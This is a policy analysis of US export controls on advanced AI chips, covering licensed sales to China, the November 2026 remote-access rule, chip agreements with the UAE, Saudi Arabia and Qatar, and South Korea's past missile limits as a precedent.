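The government can check the chips' performance much better than their use, because the laboratory test takes place in the United States. Once the chips are in China, the customer does the daily screening. BIS can ask questions, but it has had few staff in China to check the answers. In 2023 a House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that two American export control officers in China had made an average of 55 end-user checks a year between 2016 and 2021, with about 4,000 licences active, according to VOA's *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*. The committee put the share of licences checked at under 0.01%, but its own figures give about 1.4%. Those checks predate the AI chip controls, so they indicate how limited inspection was before BIS also had to find out who uses a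 data centre, which is harder.

Trump also wanted the US government to receive 25% of the revenue. The conditions BIS summarised in the January rule do not include this payment, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, prohibits fees in connection with licence applications. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a 25% tariff announced at the same time may have been a way around the prohibition. The chips are mostly made abroad and have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports before they go on to China.

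### What the licensing records show

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications for Nvidia and AMD chips, after deciding that withholding them was against the national interest. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from RedState, a conservative outlet critical of the sales, quotes the committee's release. Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, BIS received applications to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approved the sale of 879,000, or about 26%.

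Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* compares some of the approvals with what the buyers wanted:

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
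| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

Critics objected that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's armed forces. That figure is correct for the Pentagon's list as it stood in November. During the months the records cover, however, Tencent was the only approved buyer on the list, apart from a short period in February when the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD and then withdrew them. Tencent's share of the approvals was about 17%. The list is also separate from the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies, and a company on the Pentagon's list can still receive a licence. Even so, the Pentagon had publicly listed Tencent about a year before BIS approved 150,000 chips for it.

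Some of the lesser-known buyers raise more basic doubts. Attack of the Fanboy, summarising reporting by *The New York Times*, says reporters visited the Chinese offices of two firms in the records, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, and found them empty. No one there had heard of either firm. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, called them "fake companies" and said it would be of tremendous concern if the Commerce Department had granted them approvals. His wording leaves open whether it had. Nvidia also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, also citing the *Times*, reports that this firm's parent has family ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a customer that Nvidia had stopped supplying. The application does not mean the sale was approved, but it shows that reviewers may need detailed knowledge of a buyer's owners.

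According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone else) as "low" in every application. Both companies stood to earn money from the sales.

According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which it said added significant national security requirements. This reply answers the charge that the department had acted outside its rules, but does not explain how it had checked individual buyers. Nvidia said the government had reviewed its applications for more than six months and imposed strict conditions.

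Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. None had arrived by May 2026, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. For much of the year the Chinese government did more than American licensing to hold back the chips, because it did not allow the purchases until about July. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those the US government had approved.

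### The March plan and the move to remote access

In March 2026, press reports described a new plan for the rest of the world that would have revived the idea of tiers, with conditions including on-site inspections and assurances from the buyer's government. BIS did not adopt that system in its November rule. Instead, it required an ordinary licence for orders of any size to the countries it considered risky, and for data centres it relied on the records that exporters collect about their customers. Under the rule, BIS still considers how well foreign governments cooperate when it decides on licences, but companies do most of the checking.

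The November rule dealt with a gap that had been visible for years. American rules restricted where chips went and who bought them, but a company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

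BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", but keeps the existing chip classifications. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

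Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, the other embargoed countries or Macau. The control applies wherever the data centre is, even if an American company owns it. A customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is treated as Chinese.

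Several provisions make this harder to evade:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the capacity at separate sites if a network lets them share work as a single system. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.
- **Customers' customers.** The rule also covers a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to one. The exporter therefore has to ask what the data centre's customers do, as well as who they are.
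- **Presumed knowledge.** The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exporter can still go ahead if it first resolves the doubt.
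- **Later changes of use.** A data centre that already has its chips needs permission before it starts to provide restricted customers with more than the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are.

Data centres that already provided that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so a dependent company in Malaysia may keep a large Chinese customer if it gets a licence.

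BIS exempted computing that serves only *commercial recommender systems*, such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content. The exemption covers a large commercial use that BIS considers less dangerous, but someone must check what software is running, because the same chips can later be used to train a language model. Katten also found the exemption unclear, because the regulation exempts recommender systems, while its introduction states that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

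BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any use, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for dealings among companies that the United States has already approved.

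BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed are import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status under American export rules. Malaysia has signed no agreement to police Chinese use of its data centres, but the warning gives it a strong reason to police that use.

### How much training 12 million TPP allows

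With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach it sooner, at around 330 B200s. To convert the chips into training compute, suppose that a Chinese company rents 760 H100s for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) without interruption, calculates at 16 bits and achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 760 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

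If it could do all the work at 8 bits with the same efficiency, it would get about twice as much. At 16 bits, the same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The threshold therefore severely limits a developer that wants to train a frontier model in a single rented cluster.

WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low", less than half of the low-volume allowance under the Diffusion Rule, but the two limits apply to different things. The allowance covered chips that a buyer outside the embargoed countries could acquire in a year, while the threshold covers computing power that Chinese companies can rent at any one time, with no limit on how long they rent it.

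It is less clear whether the limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all of them combined. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for *a* restricted company, which could let several Chinese customers each use up to 760 H100s at the same site. WilmerHale's account suggests a single total for all of them. Morrison Foerster expects companies to raise this question in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

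On either reading, a company might stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, since BIS adds up only linked sites. This would help less with a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange data, than with running finished models for many users, which separate machines can do. The threshold therefore probably restricts the training of Chinese models in rented data centres more than their everyday use.

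### The case for the controls and the objections

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI has military uses and that Chinese companies need large amounts of computing power to build it. The United States and its partners supply most of the best chips, so they can limit Chinese companies' computing power without knowing what happens in any particular laboratory. Supporters consider the remote-access rule overdue because a ban on selling 10,000 chips to a Chinese company does little if the company can use the same chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

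The January rule let more chips into China, so its supporters have to defend it on different grounds. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that one defender in Congress pointed to its ban on military users and its controls on remote access. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House panel, called the policy a strategic mistake and noted that a month earlier the Justice Department had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Legal sales could in principle make smuggling less attractive, but they could also make smuggled chips harder to spot, since a Chinese data centre might lawfully own the same model.

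An older objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. The Congressional Research Service reports this argument but adds that China's policies already aimed at self-reliance, and that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improve. Both points fit what happened in 2026, when Beijing was slow to allow the H200 even though Washington had offered it. If China would limit its dependence anyway, the United States loses less influence through controls than critics suppose and would gain less by relaxing them, because supplying chips gives it leverage only while China wants to buy them.

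The Congressional Research Service also reports that former officials worried the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. In any agreement that uses chips as a reward, if the supplier will relax a limit for 25% of the revenue, the dependent party has reason to wait for a better price instead of accepting the limit as fixed.

Exporters accept the principle of controls more readily than the details. In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called export controls an important tool for safeguarding national security. The November rule is hard to comply with because a chip seller must now find out who ultimately controls the customers of a data centre it does not run, and what those customers do for their own customers. Data centres have commercial reasons to keep some of this confidential. National Law Review's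 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need permission. Private companies must therefore do most of the verification, though they can only ask for documents and have no power to search.

Lawyers also question whether BIS has the authority for the rule. The Export Control Reform Act governs exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud computing. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. BIS went ahead with the rule anyway. WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of it. BIS can argue that it still controls the chip and only attaches a condition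 on how the owner uses it. That argument is stronger for a new shipment than for a chip that a foreign company bought years ago without the condition.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction dates from 2023. That year it banned unlicensed shipments of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and it now maintains that those words always covered a data centre where a Chinese company remotely rented more than half the computing power. It has encouraged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the 2023 text did not expressly cover rented computing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable. A data centre operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice may have done business that BIS now regards as unlawful.

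Buyer states have also objected. China's foreign ministry argued in 2023 that the controls undermined the rights of Chinese companies and contradicted the principles of a market economy. Partner governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, which capped all countries' purchases, including those of friendly countries. The November rule has no such caps, but it treats companies in the same country differently. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence if its supplier reports them, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Holland & Knight note that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot become "authorized" designers under the new rule, so factories will need a licence to deliver those designers' advanced chips unless BIS has already approved the designer.

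These governments can cooperate in the hope of better treatment, look for other suppliers, or try to negotiate their own arrangement with Washington.

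## Chip agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all obtained American approval for large chip purchases since 2025. The UAE has gone furthest, and much of its effort went into securing chips for G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres, trains language models and rents out computing power through a subsidiary, Core42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so conditions on G42 in practice also bind the state. G42 has money and access to cheap energy, but it can't get the best chips without American permission.

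### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 used to work with Huawei, a Chinese company that runs data centres and develops its own AI chips. From October 2023, American companies needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East, because US officials feared that Chinese companies would use the region to get chips they couldn't buy directly, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

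In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42's promise to divest from Huawei made the investment possible, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Around the same time, G42 reportedly assured American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports that G42 dropped its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in 2024.

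These promises limited whose equipment G42 used and which companies it owned, but left it free to build any model. They are fairly easy to check, since an inspector can look at hardware and shareholdings. They also made G42 more dependent on the United States, because once it had given up Huawei, the obvious alternative to Nvidia, an American refusal to sell would do more damage.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets out duties on security, export compliance and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft described it as binding when it announced the investment. Despite the name, the parties are the two companies, which negotiated it in consultation with their governments. It is therefore a private contract, which Microsoft can enforce and the two companies can amend, unless the unpublished text requires the governments' consent.

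### The May 2025 framework

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. They also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, whose best-known terms come from press reports. Hawkins (2025), in *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE in Trump AI diplomacy step*, reported that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years but hadn't broken that sum down by project.

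The matching term slowed deliveries. The Commerce Department issued the first licences, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, about five months after the announcement, once the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount. None of these chips were for G42. The wait frustrated some Emirati officials, and Hawkins' sources expected the timing of further licences to depend partly on further investments. An investment is easier to verify than the use of a chip, but it doesn't show the supplier how anyone uses the chips.

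Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, confirmed that only data centres managed by approved American operators could run the Nvidia chips licensed for the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. An operator decides who can log in to the machines and can see how much computing power each customer uses. The US government can also question or prosecute an American operator at home.

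In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced processor, if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department didn't publish those requirements, and people familiar with the deal declined to describe them to Bloomberg. Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms* reports only that BIS oversees them.

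The approval was large by the standards of the previous administration. Nvidia's published specifications put a GB300 processor at about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, against 989 trillion for the H100:

35,000 × 2,500 ÷ 989 ≈ 88,000 H100s

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at about 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, outside its scheme for vetted companies. Suppose that G42 uses all its chips for one training run at 40% of their peak speed. After 33 days (about 2.86 million seconds), its training compute is

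2,500 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 35,000 × 2.86 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

That matches the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. The chip ceiling limited how many runs of this size G42 could do in a year, but it was too high to prevent any single run.

### The July 2026 rule

The ceiling lasted about eight months as a limit on what G42 could buy. On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from its lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. For advanced chips, however, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted only certain recipients, which the rule's text in the Federal Register divides into three classes:

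| Approved recipients | What they may receive | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Advanced chips without a licence; other sensitive goods under a licence exception | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Advanced chips without a licence | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Advanced chips without a licence; other sensitive goods under a licence exception | None |

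Every end user of a shipment and the company that finally receives it must be on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors don't count as government agencies, so a company owned by a ministry doesn't share the ministry's status. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. BIS said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticises press accounts that described military goods, satellites and chips as licence-free for the whole country.

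BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's own export controls and its military cooperation with the United States, including in the war with Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration and found the White House more receptive after the UAE joined the fighting. The officials pointed to India, whose trade status had improved after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner, a title the UAE has held since 2024. The dependence was mutual, because the United States wanted military help and money from the UAE.

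The text sets no numerical limit on the chips G42 may buy, but G42's approval lasts only 270 days, so it has a reason to buy as many as it can before 6 April.

### What it would take to become a US company

BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply for approval again. In the regulation itself, however, a note to the list of approved companies provides that their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note makes no exception for a company that has become American, so a restructured G42 would still need BIS to act before the deadline.

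BIS didn't define "U.S. companies". Becoming one could mean registering in an American state, which a lawyer can arrange in days, or selling a majority of the shares to American investors. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests a compromise in which G42 would place its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board. The American export control experts EnterpriseAM consulted had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether to take it seriously.

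In the same rule, BIS called the eight American firms "U.S.-headquartered", but it didn't use that term to describe what G42 must become. If BIS applied its usual headquarters test, a G42 registered in Delaware but run from Abu Dhabi would fail it.

According to the reprinted Journal article, Emirati officials had indicated by July that G42 planned to become mostly owned by American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake. G42 has confirmed neither account. It told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

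June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep G42's current status than to restructure the company. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as the United States sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. That seems plausible, because an undefined condition gives Washington something to offer or demand in later negotiations. Without a definition, G42 could also sell a majority of its shares and then learn that the buyer was unacceptable or that it had kept too much control.

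As of early December 2026, BIS had not publicly defined the term or extended the deadline, and G42 had not announced a sale. Core42 was still expanding. Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026) reports that on 2 December Core42 promoted a new programme for software companies that want to sell to Emirati government bodies and banks through its cloud service.

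### Chinese customers and the November rule

BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 left these approvals in place, as Holland & Knight explain, but the approvals don't exempt G42 from the rule's limit on computing for Chinese companies. BIS put the new control in Part 744 of the regulations, and it had warned in July that its list doesn't override the restrictions on end uses in that part.

Each GB300 has a TPP of about 40,000, calculated at 16 bits, so 300 of them would reach the rule's threshold of 12 million. That is less than 1% of the number the Commerce Department approved in November 2025. G42 can serve small Chinese customers without a licence, but it needs one to serve those that want to train large models.

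The rule may also affect G42's own model developers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it covers models trained for or supplied to Chinese companies. This restricts whom a model is for, not how capable it is. The rule may be awkward to apply to open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download without becoming customers. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined the alliance.

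### No known limit on G42's models

No published term of these agreements limits which models G42 may train. The July rule does not cap training compute, list forbidden capabilities or require testing before a model's release. By contrast, the UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States directly prohibits uranium enrichment on Emirati soil. The unpublished requirements of November 2025 or the assurances between Microsoft and G42 could include such a limit on models, but no public evidence suggests that they do. American officials have consistently described their worry as the diversion of chips to China.

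Outsiders can read only some of the terms:

| Term | How it became public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free chips until April 2027, for approved end users only | Published rule | Exporters and BIS |
| Security and reporting duties from November 2025 | Government announcement; wording secret | BIS |
| Quota of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Press reports | Not disclosed |
| Dollar-for-dollar investment | Press reports; a US official confirmed that investment plans came first | Commerce Department |
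| Microsoft–G42 assurances | Company announcement; full text unpublished | Microsoft |
| Tracking of chips and users | G42's statement of intent | G42, with information for US officials |

The last of these is the most ambitious. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build an "enhanced assurance framework" for its American chips. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. He said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" into whether anyone was accessing G42's clusters improperly. Cryptographic tracking could help show that a chip is still in the right building. Establishing who is behind a customer's account is harder, because a front company can pass an identity check. Helberg also described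 the plan as voluntary, so G42 can abandon it without breaking any published rule, though it would have to explain the decision to the officials who decide on its approval.

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities against smuggling networks. The rule doesn't mention a right to inspect G42's data centres. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a stricter scheme that would let data centres receive chips under a general authorisation if they disclosed their current and potential customers, filed reports and let American officials inspect them on site. BIS abolished that scheme in November 2026. The requirements attached to G42's 2025 purchase presumably still cover the chips bought then, but the July text doesn't extend them to chips that G42 buys without a licence.

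Microsoft may know more about G42 than any government office, because it has a seat on G42's board and Core42 builds its cloud service on Azure. But a director doesn't normally see what runs on each server. Microsoft is also an investor in G42 and a business partner, so it could lose money if BIS cut off G42's chips over a violation. That gives it a reason to prevent diversion, but also a reason not to report it.

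### Humain and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval in November 2025 for the same number of chips as the UAE's G42, under the same kind of undisclosed requirements. The approval came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, where Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Humain had publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. It also announced that it would build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI.

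The UAE has been included in the regulations since July, while Humain still depends on a licence that BIS can revoke. Park told EnterpriseAM that access under such a licence "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference in treatment partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to the export control officer there, who may make it easier for Washington to see how well the country enforces the rules. She finds no clear difference between the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's links to China. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

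The UAE's advantage helps G42 less than it helps the country itself, because G42's approval expires and BIS can change the list on its own.

Qatar's deal was much larger. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the US government announced it had approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. American companies will own the data centres that house up to 200,000 of them, and the rest will go to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. QAI could therefore receive 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number approved for G42 or Humain a year earlier, though the comparison is rough without knowing which models QAI will buy.

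The US government reserves up to two-thirds of the chips for American-owned sites, which reduces what it has to verify abroad. An American owner can refuse a customer or shut down a site, and risks penalties at home if it breaks the rules. This arrangement also limits Qatar's own capacity more effectively than a promise about use would, since QAI has no automatic right to computing power in a building it doesn't own. But it doesn't limit what QAI does with its 100,000 chips. The Journal's summary of the Commerce Department's account includes no limit on models and no end date.

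### Pax Silica

The UAE and Qatar also belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure the supply of technology for AI. On 15 November 2026 the UAE and several other members signed its San Francisco Declaration. Qatar, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom attended the ceremony, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

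In the declaration, the participants affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, identify the technologies they consider sensitive, and call protecting them "a shared endeavour". They warn against theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors.

The published language doesn't show the intention to be legally bound that would make it a treaty, although the State Department describes the participants as "committing" to protect these technologies. It doesn't require a state to refuse a particular sale, admit an inspector or report a chip shipment. It sets no deadlines and creates no body to decide whether a participant has broken a promise. The earlier declaration that launched Pax Silica was also a statement of shared aims. If a member let Huawei build a data centre, the others would have no legal claim, though the United States could respond through its licensing.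 BIS's July rule doesn't make the UAE's chips conditional on membership.

The declarations may still be useful because governments that agree on which technologies are sensitive can more easily write matching export rules, which would bind companies.

### Sovereignty, security and money

Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming an American company would "fatally compromise" G42's "sovereign AI" business, which is much of what it sells. Through Core42, G42 offers governments and regulated industries computing that stays under their own legal control. But American law enforcement with a warrant can obtain data from an American company wherever the company stores it. The UAE would also lose its claim that a company from outside the United States and China can be a leading AI developer.

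The chips and the cloud software under Core42's service are American, so much of this control is arguably already gone. But a customer may reasonably distinguish between a local company that uses American products and one that American shareholders control, because only the first can put local interests ahead of its owners'.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states gain autonomy by making themselves useful to the United States. In his view, they are becoming part of America's global computing network and can serve regions that data centres in the United States can't easily reach. He describes sovereignty as a matter of degree and says open models, cheap energy and well-placed investments gradually give the Gulf more freedom. The UAE has some leverage of this kind. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American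 investment firm Silver Lake, and both would lose if G42 ran out of chips. Core42 is also building data centres in New York and Minneapolis.

The argument works better for a state that hosts computing power than for one that wants to develop models independently. An American company with billions of dollars invested in Abu Dhabi has good reason to oppose a cut-off that would leave its own data centres without chips, but much less reason to defend G42's right to train a rival model. Open models reduce the risk of losing access to software, but running them and training better ones still takes chips, and almost all the UAE's chips come from Nvidia.

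American critics fear that the agreements give away too much. When the UAE's reported quota rose from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000, some officials and legislators objected that the security obligations had not become stricter. In July, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported critics' fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The November rule partly addresses this, but it relies on G42 and its suppliers to identify the customers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE's help against Iran didn't prove that it could keep a data centre secure. The buildings are also at risk of physical damage, as attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE.

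Supporters reply that the UAE has earned its status. Helberg told Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China, and that "the vast majority" of American partners raise similar concerns. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate.

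Critics have also objected to the financial links between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump's financial disclosures show that he received $263 million from the sale. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

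The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. The order of events doesn't prove that the payment bought the chips, and the war could also explain the timing of the July rule. The condition that G42 become American would also require Tahnoon to give up some control of his company, though he might be very well paid for it. Still, the payments make it harder to trust the administration's judgement on whether G42 is secure, especially when the requirements it must meet are secret.

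Before the midterm elections in November 2026, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate the approvals if they won control of Congress. Soliman doubted that this would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states had become too dependent on each other.

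## Limits that South Korea and the UAE accepted in return for American supply

The UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States directly limits what the country may develop, unlike the published terms of its chip approvals. In 2009 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel, either of which can yield material for a bomb. In 1979 South Korea accepted an equally direct limit on the range and payload of its missiles, and it still needs American consent for much of the nuclear work that the UAE gave up. Both countries were friends of the United States and made these promises to get technology, so they resemble the buyers of AI chips more closely than a defeated state does.

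### The missile guidelines, 1979–2021

In the 1970s South Korea wanted to build its own ballistic missiles but lacked the technology. It also had a secret nuclear weapons programme, which gave Washington a reason to care about the missiles' range. Under a 1979 memorandum of understanding, South Korea limited its missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg, and the United States helped it develop them, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. South Korea based its short-range missiles on the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Missiles with a range of 180 km could reach Pyongyang from near the border, but not the far north of North Korea.

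The limit had to cover both range and payload because a rocket flies further with a lighter load. Under a range limit alone, South Korea could have built a large missile, rated its range with a heavy warhead and later fitted a light one.

Over four decades the two governments raised the ceilings and then abolished them. Yang, in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*, traces the steps:

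| Date | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American help with missile development |
| January 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joins an export control group |
| October 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | Heavier payloads allowed at shorter ranges |
| Late 2017 | 800 km | No limit | |
| July 2020 | 800 km | No limit | Solid fuel allowed in space rockets |
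| May 2021 | No limit | No limit | Guidelines end |

South Korea made a different promise to secure the 2001 revision. NTI reports that it had to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. The United States therefore gained some control over South Korea's missile exports while giving up some control over which missiles it built. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) points out that the new ceiling matched the range and payload at which the regime's strictest controls began.

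North Korea's behaviour drove most of the later changes. The 2012 revision came two years after North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. It allowed a range of 800 km, enough to hit any part of the North from the middle of South Korea. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* links the end of the payload limit to the North's sixth nuclear test, in 2017. That change also weakened the range limit, because a missile built to carry two tonnes for 800 km can carry half a tonne much further.

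The guidelines also covered space rockets, because rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with those that deliver warheads. Solid-fuelled rockets are cheaper to fuel and quicker to launch, as the Arms Control Association explains, so military planners value them too. The two governments did not lift the restrictions on solid fuel for space rockets until July 2020. The day after they did, President Moon Jae-in called for "missile sovereignty". Ten months later he and President Biden ended the guidelines.

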